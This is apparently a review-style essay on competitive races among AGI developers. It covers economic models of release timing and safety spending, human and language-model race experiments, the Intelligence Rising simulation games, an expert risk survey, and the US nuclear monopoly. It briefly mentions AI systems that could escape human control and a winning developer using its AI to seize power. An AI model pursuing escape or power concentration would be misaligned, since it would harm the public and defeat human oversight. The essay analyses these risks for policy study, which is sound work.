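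Suppose that a safe system earns a lone seller 1 in each period, and an unsafe one costs it 5 in liability. If 20% of systems are unsafe, releasing one without testing loses 0.2 on average. If tests catch every fault, the two firms would do better jointly by waiting to test. But suppose a firm that releases early keeps 78% of the market after its rival arrives, instead of the 50% it would have if they arrived together. The extra 28 percentage points benefit the early firm only if both systems are safe, since otherwise at least one firm will not be selling.

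If the two systems' faults are unrelated, both are safe 64% of the time. Releasing early then gains a firm 0.64 × 0.28, or about 0.18, which is less than the 0.2 it loses. If the systems share all their faults, both are safe 80% of the time, and the gain rises to 0.22. Each firm then releases early, even though both would be better off waiting. Similar technology therefore gives developers more reason to hurry, and it also makes them miss the same flaws, as the tests of language models suggested.

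Firms may rush even when their faults are unrelated. If one firm is going early, joining it costs the other only 0.1, because the two split the market and its liabilities, and the gain is still 0.18. Each firm goes early because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by the fear of missing out.

Firms can also wait too long to release when tests are poor and their systems are alike. Each firm can then learn a lot about its own system from the other's release, so each would prefer the other to go first. Sometimes only one firm releases early, or neither does, even though their combined profits would be highest if both did. In the general case, as systems become more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long. If the danger is great enough, they stay out of the market whether they compete or cooperate.

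Choi and colleagues assume that a firm survives its rival's failure and can learn from it. That is reasonable for a faulty chatbot or a self-driving car, but not for a system that could escape human control. Their results on premature release apply more widely, because they come from the value of being first. But the researchers compare two competing firms with two firms acting as one, and do not show how a third or fourth competitor would change the results.

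### Two, three and four developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) estimates the effect of each additional developer. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its figures are scenario calculations with illustrative inputs. They cover the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable, while 5% always goes to safety research.

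Slowing down has a benefit and a cost. Researchers know more about safety by the time they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer living with dangerous systems at that level. Gan defines the value of a month as the amount by which one more month of delay reduces total hazard. A developer accepts the delay only if that value is above a certain hurdle. With N competing developers, the hurdle is:

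Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The first part comes from impatience. A developer prefers to be paid sooner, so a month's delay costs it r, which Gan sets at 0.25%. If one of N developers slows down alone, it can remove only its own share of the industry's hazard, 1/N. A month's delay therefore has to be N times as valuable to be worth the cost.

The second part comes from the contest for market leadership. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, and is about 7.5%. N − 1 is the number of rivals the developer could take the prize from. π is the prize as a share of everything the developers have at stake. Gan makes the prize three times as large as the rest of one developer's value, so π is 3/(3 + N). As developers join, π falls, but N − 1 rises faster.

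| | Impatience | Contest | Hurdle (a month) | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| A common rule for all | 0.25% | none | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

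Four developers already spend everything they can on capability, so adding a fifth makes no difference. In these figures, Gan divides a fixed total hazard among the developers, so risk rises only because each one hurries more as others join. In another version, where every developer brings its own fixed hazard, each may go slower as others join, but total risk still rises from one developer to five.

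Gan took two of the model's inputs, the 75% for three developers and the 18 months, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three developers would race at that speed. The model's results are the differences from that starting point, and they depend on how dangerous Gan assumes the period to be. If Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe for three racing developers, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller reduction in percentage points.

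Reducing the number of developers from three to two does far less good than binding all three to a common rule. With only one developer (N = 1), there is no contest and the hurdle falls to r, the same as under a common rule. So this model favours a single winner over several teams racing without an enforceable speed limit, but not over several teams that keep to one.

Competition for the prize causes much of the risk. If developers stayed separate but speed no longer helped them win, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If they still competed for the prize but took full account of the danger they created, it would fall to 33%. Competing for the prize and failing to account for the danger reinforce each other, so Gan averages over the order in which the two could be removed, and attributes about 65% of the gap between racing and a common rule to the competition. In the lower-risk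 case, the share is 44%.

Devoting more computing power to safety without limiting speed also helps less than it might. When Gan raises the share that every developer devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, developers put all their remaining computing power into capability. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. For the same reason, Gan does not expect the voluntary White House accord to slow the race.

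### Slowing down alone and publishing everything

Gan tested whether one careful developer could slow the race by its own example. When one of the three developers slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduced the share of their computing power spent on capabilities only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the improvement that a rule for everyone would bring.

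Most of that fall comes from the developer's own slowdown, not from the example it sets for its rivals. Gan assigns each developer a third of the industry's hazard, so a developer that nearly stops removes almost a third of the total by itself. If its rivals had not slowed at all, the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61%.

Rivals might even speed up when one developer slows down. For small changes from an equal race among N developers, Gan finds that rivals slow down too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the rest of one developer's value. That threshold is zero with two developers, so when one slows down, the other always does too. It rises to 3 with three developers and 8 with four. A careful developer that slows down is therefore more likely to make its rivals speed up in a crowded race, which qualifies the hopeful finding of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues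 about commitments to go slower.

In the model, developers that must publish each advance in capability as soon as they make it choose the same slow pace as they would under a common rule. Nobody can get ahead, so speed no longer helps anyone win the prize. Each developer's research also advances everyone's AI, which raises the whole industry's hazard, and each developer has to weigh all of that danger against its own impatience.

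Gan calls this an ideal that real releases would not reach. If developers publish after a delay, whoever makes a discovery first keeps a head start until it is published. Developers may also keep some research secret, and rivals abroad can read what they publish. The calculation also leaves out malicious users, who had worried OpenAI's founders. An unscrupulous reader who published nothing would have everyone else's advances as well as their own. So the result suggests that openness could be useful among developers who can check each other, but it gives much weaker support for publishing to the world.

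### When two rivals slow down unaided

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one rate of spending and keeps to it, but real companies can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race, slow down or pause at any moment. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises steadily. While the more advanced firm stays below the threshold, there is no danger. When it is above the threshold, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk does not shrink as the firm moves further above the threshold.

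Fudenberg and Koh describe what they call pacing, in which two firms that are level at the threshold advance only as fast as safety does. If one gets ahead, the other races to catch up. The leader may go beyond the threshold, but then pauses until either safety or its rival reaches it.

Pacing costs the firms money, because progress by both raises the profits of both. Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if the firms raced, and safety advances at a quarter of their top speed. If they paced themselves to match safety, profits would grow by only 5% a year. Starting from the threshold, they are jointly better off pacing only if the risk of disaster from racing is equivalent to more than 15% a year.

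Even then, each firm might be tempted to jump ahead. Fudenberg and Koh looked for equilibria in which firms respond only to the current positions of the two competitors and the threshold. They found three cases:

- If the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint by both firms is not.
- If it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.
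- If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, since the firms have to give up less speed. Patience does too, because a patient firm cares more about the profits that a disaster would destroy. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Greater danger deters racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Tan's, because the models differ in what a firm can achieve by stopping. Tan's companies expect AGI to arrive whatever they do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the more advanced firm's progress, so a leader that pauses makes itself safer and gives its rival a reason to avoid going further. Which model is closer to reality may depend on whether leading companies believe their competitors would respond to a pause.

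Rivals can respond to a firm that breaks a pause only after they notice. Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its new system. If deployment comes six months after development, a firm can break a pause and work at full speed for six months before its rival notices. A longer delay allows a larger lead, which makes cheating more attractive. Secrecy about internal models therefore makes it harder for rivals to slow down without outside help.

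This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams were always safest when they knew nothing. In their model, teams choose a level of safety once, and a leader who knows a rival is close has a reason to cut it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other's moves, so being able to see each other lets each discourage the other from cheating. Both effects could occur among real developers. Publishing every company's exact position might intensify a close race. Inspections that only checked whether companies were keeping to a limit would support restraint and reveal less.

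Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms. With a third or fourth, each firm would have more rivals to monitor, and one defector could push the industry past the safety threshold for everyone. Their result is therefore encouraging for two evenly matched firms that can observe each other, but less informative about a race among six.

### Power and error correction

In all these models, catastrophe is mainly a failure of the AI. None includes the harm to the public if a developer succeeds and then uses its AI to take control. The enmity parameter in Armstrong and colleagues' model comes closest, but it measures only how much a competitor minds losing.

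Gan's figures can show how much this omission matters. A lone developer would go slowly and face about a 6% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% for three in a race. Suppose that a lone developer that succeeded might establish a permanent dictatorship, but three developers never would. If the dictatorship would be as bad as the catastrophe, the lone developer would still be the better choice unless its chance of establishing one after succeeding was above 73%. In Gan's lower-risk case, where three developers face a 25% chance of catastrophe, that threshold falls to 22%. If a permanent dictatorship would be twice as bad as the catastrophe, both thresholds halve. A common rule would give several developers the same 6% risk without putting one of them in charge, provided that someone could enforce it.

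The models also leave out most of the ways teams correct each other. In Choi and colleagues' model, one firm can learn from another's release, but in the other models nobody inspects a rival's system, finds a flaw in it or passes on a better safety method. In Gan's racing calculations, knowledge about safety grows with time and safety spending regardless of the number of developers, so a third developer adds to the pressure without contributing ideas that help the other two.

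In Gan's sensitivity tests, three developers learning about safety at the ordinary rate face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Learning one and a half times as fast lowers it to 59%, and learning twice as fast lowers it to 44%. Two developers learning at the ordinary rate face 53%. As a rough estimate, the third developer would therefore have to speed up everyone's safety research by somewhere between 50% and 100% to make up for the extra racing it causes.

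## Experiments, simulation games and expert surveys

Economic models predict what teams would do if they calculated their interests correctly. Real people might panic when a rival pulls ahead, or show restraint the models don't predict. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on the race to AGI, so researchers have watched people and language models play simplified races, organized role-play exercises, and asked experts which dangers worry them most.

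### A race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps.

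Unsafe development also paid better in the short run. If both players chose safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

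The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race never faced a setback.

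The rules imply these average payoffs over nine rounds for players who never change their choice:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10%, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, each player does best by matching the other, as in the earlier example of two companies that race because each expects the other to.

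Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment. From the second round on, they played unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the two higher levels and expected people to be more careful at 90%, but found no clear difference. They added the 10% group after revising their model based on the first results.

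People may have ignored the difference between a maximum risk of 60% and one of 90% because a player can win with very little unsafe play. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe move in nine rounds wins the whole prize instead of half. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that move carries only a 10% chance of a setback and raises the player's expected payoff from 59 to about 99. The second team in Armstrong and colleagues' model has the same incentive to cut safety just enough to get ahead.

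Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for what did predict unsafe play. In one version of this exploratory analysis, the odds that a player chose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players who started with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to play unsafe later. Players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, barely predicted how they played. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that cautious people will stay cautious in a race, although the gambles didn't test how moral the players were.

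The evidence that players copied their rivals is weaker than it first looks. In a second analysis that accounted for each pair's general level of unsafe play, the estimated effect of the rival's last move dropped by more than half and fell just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs that played unsafely throughout.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is even less certain. When both players had just played safe, the one ahead was less likely to switch to unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed versions of the analysis. For players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed. Because players get ahead by making unsafe moves, it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that produced it. Fernández Domingos and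 Han therefore describe their findings as associations rather than causal effects.

If people who fall behind do take more risks, that complicates the case for one careful developer. A long lead might let the leader be careful but make its rivals desperate. The leader would then need to restrain them, or they would need a reason to accept second place. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing whether commitments, monitoring or a coordinated slowdown could keep players who are behind from trying to catch up unsafely.

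The experiment cannot show whether competition itself made players act less safely, because every player had exactly one rival. It also left out the economic models' assumption that a catastrophe harms the losers as well as the winner. Players could see each other's last move and exact progress, which real developers often hide.

### More players, and players that are language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same race with language models and extended it to as many as five companies. In the larger races, two small OpenAI models each played against copies of themselves. They chose unsafe development this often:

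| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Pham and colleagues found that unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of companies and depended far more on which model was playing than on the size of the group. This is weak evidence at most against the economic models in which each extra team adds to the pressure. They ran only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level, and they warn against treating the differences between group sizes as the effect of adding competitors.

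One reason is that each added competitor also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. Under the rules for larger groups, three companies that all play safe earn about 0.33 units each per round, four earn nothing, and five lose 0.2 each. The study also had no matching two-company races for comparison.

Copies of one model are also poor substitutes for independent developers. If a model tends to act cautiously, a race between five copies of it will look like a race between five cautious companies. The results then reflect that model's habits more than the effects of competition. Real developers share some assumptions, as the research on correlated errors suggests, but they have different owners, budgets and staff.

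Pham and colleagues also checked whether a language model could follow the game at all. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that did not play in the larger races:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recalling the rules | 97% |
| Scoring the end of the race | 53% |
| Working out the current state of the race | 37% |
| Updating that state after a move | 22% |
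| Calculating an expected payoff | 17% |

A model that gets the rules right but loses track of who is ahead can still produce a plausible series of moves. Someone reading only those moves might conclude that it was responding to pressure from a rival when it had the rival's position wrong. The models in the larger races may have followed the game better than Qwen did, but the published test does not cover them.

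Small changes in wording could also alter the results. In one set of trials, the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and presented the same game through different stories. The story affected Qwen's play only when P meant safe. In other trials, a sentence describing the company's executive as fond of risk rather than averse to it raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

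A model that plays unsafe about as often as people do may still behave quite differently. In the first five rounds of the two-company races, GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe 54% of the time and people 56%. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did, but it helped little in predicting what GPT-5.4-nano did. Other models ranged from 17% unsafe play for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

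Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. For a player facing a copy of itself, that is close to the best policy in the payoff table above. People were much less consistent. A simulation that used Opus 5 to represent the executives of AI companies might therefore predict that raising a company's own losses from an accident would stop a race, even though there was no difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90% in the human experiment.

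These simulations are inexpensive to run, so they can help researchers choose which rules or risk levels to test on people. They are poor evidence about whether two developers would be more careful than five. An experiment with human players that changed only the number of companies would be much better evidence.

### Races with governments, spies and treaties

Neither of these experiments includes a government, a stolen model or an agreement to slow down. Role-play exercises can include all of them, but they are much less controlled. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024.

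A typical session had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. On each turn, every team could take two actions of almost any kind, such as signing a treaty, recruiting scientists or hacking a rival. Teams also divided their research effort among the branches of a chart of future AI technologies. Each team made its choices without knowing the others' and could keep some of its own secret. A facilitator then decided what happened.

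The most advanced systems on the chart would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Several teams often reached that level together on the final turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this pattern "winners take all", in contrast to the usual "winner takes all". It offers some support for doubting that a race to AGI will produce a single winner.

The rules helped produce that pattern, though. A team could publish a basic discovery that its rivals then used, or the facilitator could announce that someone else had made it. The turns also hide small leads, because teams that would have finished at different times can finish on the same turn.

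The rules also affected how dangerous it was for several teams to finish together. Each team rolled dice to determine whether its AI was safe, and the story ended badly if any of them failed. The game therefore assumed, as the urn argument does, that one failure is enough for a bad outcome, so it cannot show whether aligned systems could protect people from a misaligned one.

The players' choices are more informative than the dice rolls. Companies usually raced each other, and they often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it in their own research. Teams broke promises and concealed projects. In one example, a company signed a treaty promising to finish its safety research before advancing further, then kept advancing in secret. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events, so a team could not assume its lead would last.

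In the simulation games, American companies generally sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China. The losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Rendall and colleagues raised the same danger in reply to Aschenbrenner's plan for an American lead. But players risk nothing by starting a war, while a real president would have to consider actual deaths and might be far more reluctant.

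Players' negotiations also usually failed once the race was nearly over, and governments that reached a hurried agreement often broke it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best chance of a good ending came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time, and agreed on strong verification methods. Even then, a dice roll usually decided whether the AI was safe.

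The experience made the facilitators more worried that a race could lead to war. It also made them more willing to accept China reaching advanced AI first, especially under an agreement that guaranteed the independence of Western states. They think agreements that protect both democratic and non-democratic governments are critical to a good outcome. Such a guarantee would make losing the race less harmful, much as lower enmity does in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

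These lessons warrant caution. The three people who ran the games also helped design them, judged the players' actions and helped write the analysis. They filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory for many of the others. They also regularly compared notes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers would be. Most patterns in the analysis are described only as happening "often" or "usually", with no count.

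The players were not typical either. Groups mostly heard of the game by word of mouth, and many were already interested in AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so. That probably made the players' decisions better informed, but it also meant many arrived with similar ideas about how an AI race would go.

Some of the findings follow directly from the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would run ahead unless governments acted early, and they report that governments were usually too slow to regulate. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), a description of the game written after its first 30 sessions, lists education and identifying critical decisions among the game's aims. Intelligence Rising is better suited to those aims than to estimating how often a race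 would end in war or with a single winner. Playing it can show a minister that her rivals might steal a model or break a treaty, which may be useful before she decides to rely on a lead in the race.

### How experts rate racing and concentrated power

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated competition in AI development and concentrated power on the same scale. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

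For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies made no extra effort to reduce the risk and then assuming that they took practical, cost-effective steps. The highest level, catastrophe, covered more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or comparable damage to things such as democracy.

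| | Competition between developers or states | Concentration of power and benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophe with no extra effort | 16.6% | 18.0% |
| Chance of catastrophe with practical steps | 7% | 11% |

Experts considered competition and concentrated power about equally serious dangers if no extra effort is made. Their estimates were 16.6% for competition, with an uncertainty range of about 12% to 22%, and 18.0% for concentrated power, with a range of about 12% to 25%. The gap between the estimates is much smaller than the uncertainty in either, so they don't show that experts clearly fear one danger more than the other.

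The experts were more hopeful about reducing the danger from competition than the danger from concentrated power. They estimated that practical steps would cut the chance of competition causing a catastrophe by more than half, compared with about two fifths for concentrated power. One expert explained that the organisations developing AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits, which makes their advantage hard to reverse by technical means. If that is right, it may be easier to reduce the danger of a race between several teams than to disperse power after one has won.

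Starting figures cannot explain the difference here. The study's organisers caution that risks with higher starting figures have more room to fall, but concentrated power started slightly higher and fell by less. However, the experts may have had different policies in mind when they imagined practical steps. Different groups of experts may also have rated the two risks, since the number rating each of the study's 24 risks varied from 34 to 163.

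Experts also chose the three risks that worried them most, including risks outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and concentrated power came second, at 23.5%. Competition was not among the five most common choices, perhaps partly because a race does harm by making other disasters more likely. Someone worried about a rushed and misaligned system might choose "dangerous capabilities" and leave "competition" off the list.

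For the same reason, the two percentages cannot be used directly to measure the risks of a several-team and a single-winner outcome. The study's category for concentrated power includes the unfair distribution of wealth, which could happen as easily with five leading companies as with one. Its category for competition includes rivalry between states, which would continue even if each country had only one AGI project. The experts were judging risks in the world of late 2025, when several companies were already competing, and nobody asked them to compare that world with one in which a careful developer was far ahead.

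The figures may be too high. The organisers note that specialists in a risk often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do, and that worried people may be more likely to join such a study. About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America. These biases matter less for comparing two risks than for judging the size of either one, unless the people most worried about power were also the most eager to take part.

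The study's definition of catastrophe also covers harms of very different sizes, from a financial loss of just over $100 billion to a permanent worldwide dictatorship. The ratings therefore do not distinguish permanent lock-in from a recoverable disaster.

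## Historical cases of a technological lead and of parallel teams

Experts can only estimate how a leader in AGI and its rivals would behave, but we know how some leaders and rivals behaved with earlier technologies. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. From 1998 to 2000, a public consortium and a private company raced to sequence the human genome. For each case, we ask how long the lead lasted, what the leader did with it, whether rivalry made anyone faster or more careless, and who caught the mistakes.

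### How long the nuclear monopoly lasted

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union on 29 August 1949, so the American lead lasted just over four years. Most people in Washington had expected longer. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, collected their forecasts, including these:

| Forecaster | When | First Soviet bomb expected |
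|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Central Intelligence Agency | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Groves ran the American bomb project and had more secret information than anyone else, yet his forecast of when the Soviets would build a bomb was the least accurate. One reason was that he had gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium. Uranium is fairly common, but most people then believed it was rare. Groves also assumed that the ruined Soviet economy could not build a nuclear industry, and did not allow for Stalin forcing it to. Because the uranium purchases were secret, he could not explain his reasoning to most of the people who heard his forecast, so they could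 not challenge it.

Gordin notes that other forecasters who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1949. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, did much better. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they advised in September 1944 that the lead would last no more than three or four years.

A careful AI developer that misjudged its lead as badly as Groves did would plan for 15 years of safety work but have only four years to do it. It would also have to watch several competitors, whereas the Americans had to estimate only one country's progress towards a weapon they already understood.

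### Why the United States did not stop the Soviet bomb

Some Americans wanted to go to war to make the US atomic monopoly permanent. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, argued to his students that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended to destroy the United States, so destroying that force first is self-defence. In late 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider allowing such a strike. Preventive war never became official policy, and President Truman later wrote that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." When Anderson recommended it in a newspaper interview in 1950, the head of the Air Force removed him from his post.

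Supporters of a single winner could cite this as a case of a powerful leader holding back on principle. But the United States also had practical reasons, which Zaidi and Dafoe describe in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). It had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. It did not know where most of the Soviet nuclear sites were. The Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe in response to an attack, and the American public was tired of war. In 1949 a study for the Joint Chiefs estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry and might make the population more determined to fight.

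We can therefore infer little from the monopoly about what a leader would do if it could easily disarm its rivals. But it does show that a country can be the only one with the world's most powerful weapon and still lack a decisive strategic advantage.

Overconfidence also discouraged a strike, because officials who expected the monopoly to last saw no need to hurry. Public support for preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb. A leading AI developer could make the same mistake by putting off restraining its rivals while they seem far behind and deciding to act only when it is too late.

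The bomb was also less useful in diplomacy than some officials had hoped. Secretary of State James Byrnes took a hard line with the Soviets in 1945, found that the bomb was not helping him, and for a time supported international control instead. In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin even though it did not yet have the bomb.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would, in the words of the Carnegie Endowment (2005), "own and control" every dangerous part of the nuclear fuel cycle, starting with the uranium mines. Countries could still run power stations under licence. The committee did not think inspections alone would be enough. It also wanted the authority to do its own research because, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains, an agency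 that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats.

The authority would have been a singleton for one technology. It would have spread its reactors and other plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the authority collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the proposal to the United Nations, made it tougher. He wanted violators to be punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, and no country could veto the punishment. He also wanted to start with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, while the Americans would hand over their bombs only at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned where the Soviet resources were and then withdrawn, having given up almost nothing.

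The Soviet counterproposal would have reversed the order by requiring every country to destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any to destroy. Each country would have punished violators under its own laws. In December 1946 ten members of the United Nations commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block it.

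A better American offer would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe think Stalin was determined to build a bomb whatever Washington proposed. He opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union, and inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb. American support for cooperation was also weak. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, which summarises a book by the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, Truman found that pursuing cooperation would be political suicide, especially once the public learned about Soviet spies.

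This history supports both sides of the dispute over AGI. The leader was willing, at least officially, to give up its lead for a common rule. But its lead made a fair exchange hard to design, because it had bombs to surrender and the other side had only secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that two equally powerful countries might have found it easier to reach a deal, although they think much else would also have had to be different.

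### Spies, published facts and teams inside one project

Espionage shortened the monopoly, though perhaps not by much. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010), Gordin said that spies gave the Soviets about 1,000 pages of relevant material. The most valuable fact, which the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall passed on separately, was that a plutonium bomb needs explosives that squeeze the plutonium from all sides. A uranium bomb can work by firing one piece of uranium into another down a tube, but plutonium, which is easier to obtain in quantity, goes off too early in such a device. The Soviets still had to work out how to build the squeezing mechanism.

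The Americans revealed a great deal about the bomb in public. Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb was possible, which the Manhattan Project's scientists had not known when they started. Six days later the government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. Groves approved the report because he thought it would help the Soviets very little, but the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Gordin thinks that even without spies, the Soviets would have had a bomb not much later than they did.

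The Manhattan Project had already absorbed Britain's bomb project. Britain began serious work first, but ran short of resources and sent its experts, including Fuchs, to join the Americans. A merger can bring in a rival's security problems along with its talent, but keeping the British out would not have protected the secret about plutonium, because Hall was American.

A single project can still try several methods at once. The Manhattan Project made both uranium and plutonium, and built a gun-type bomb that used uranium and an implosion bomb that used plutonium. When the gun design proved useless for plutonium, the project could still use it with uranium. In the Soviet Union, Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the bomb project, set up parallel laboratories to check the spies' reports, since some of the information might have been planted. He also kept a separate team of German scientists working on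 a bomb in case the Soviet team failed.

These teams caught technical errors but were not independent in any other way. The scientists in Beria's laboratories could not tell him to stop the project, only that a stolen design was wrong. Gordin finds little sign that Soviet scientists wanted to tell him to stop. Their later memoirs and letters contain almost no moral doubt about arming Stalin, because they felt the Americans had already settled whether anyone should build the bomb. The director of a single AGI project could get good technical checks by copying Beria's arrangement, but would still need outsiders who could object to the project itself.

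### What a second nuclear power changed

The Soviet test made the United States go faster. American scientists had debated since 1942 whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which can be far more destructive than an atomic bomb. In October 1949 most of those consulted were against it, but the Soviet test had given supporters a new argument, and in January 1950 Truman ordered an all-out effort to build one. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union followed. Gordin thinks the Soviets would almost certainly have built one even if the Americans had not. The number of nuclear weapons in the world rose from more than 100 in 1949 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

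The Soviet test may also have helped start the Korean War. Kim Il Sung asked Stalin for permission to invade South Korea now that the Soviets had the bomb. Stalin agreed, although he knew that the test had used up the only Soviet bomb.

People who favour several teams can reply that the only nuclear attacks happened when only one country had the bomb. Soviet physicists gave deterrence as a reason for working on the bomb. But the United States considered using nuclear weapons in Korea after its monopoly ended, and drew up plans to bomb Cuba in 1962. Decades without a nuclear war are some evidence that deterrence works, but they don't show how close it came to failing.

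The comparison between nuclear weapons and AGI is weakest on the value of a lead. A country that has the bomb four years before its rival can build a stockpile, but those bombs can't help design better ones, as an AI system might. If an AI system's research ability doubled every year, a developer four years ahead would have a system 16 times as productive as its rival's. If it doubled every three months, the system would be about 65,000 times as productive. The advantage from nuclear weapons also levels off once a country can absorb an attack and still retaliate, and nobody knows whether AI has a similar limit.

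Theft would also matter more with AGI than it did with the atomic bomb. Fuchs told the Soviets how to build a bomb, but they still had to find uranium and build an entire industry. Someone who steals a finished AI model needs only enough computers to run it. Rivals may also find it harder to learn that a developer has reached AGI, because a training run leaves nothing like the radioactive dust that the Americans filtered from the air over the North Pacific to detect the Soviet test.

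### The race for the human genome

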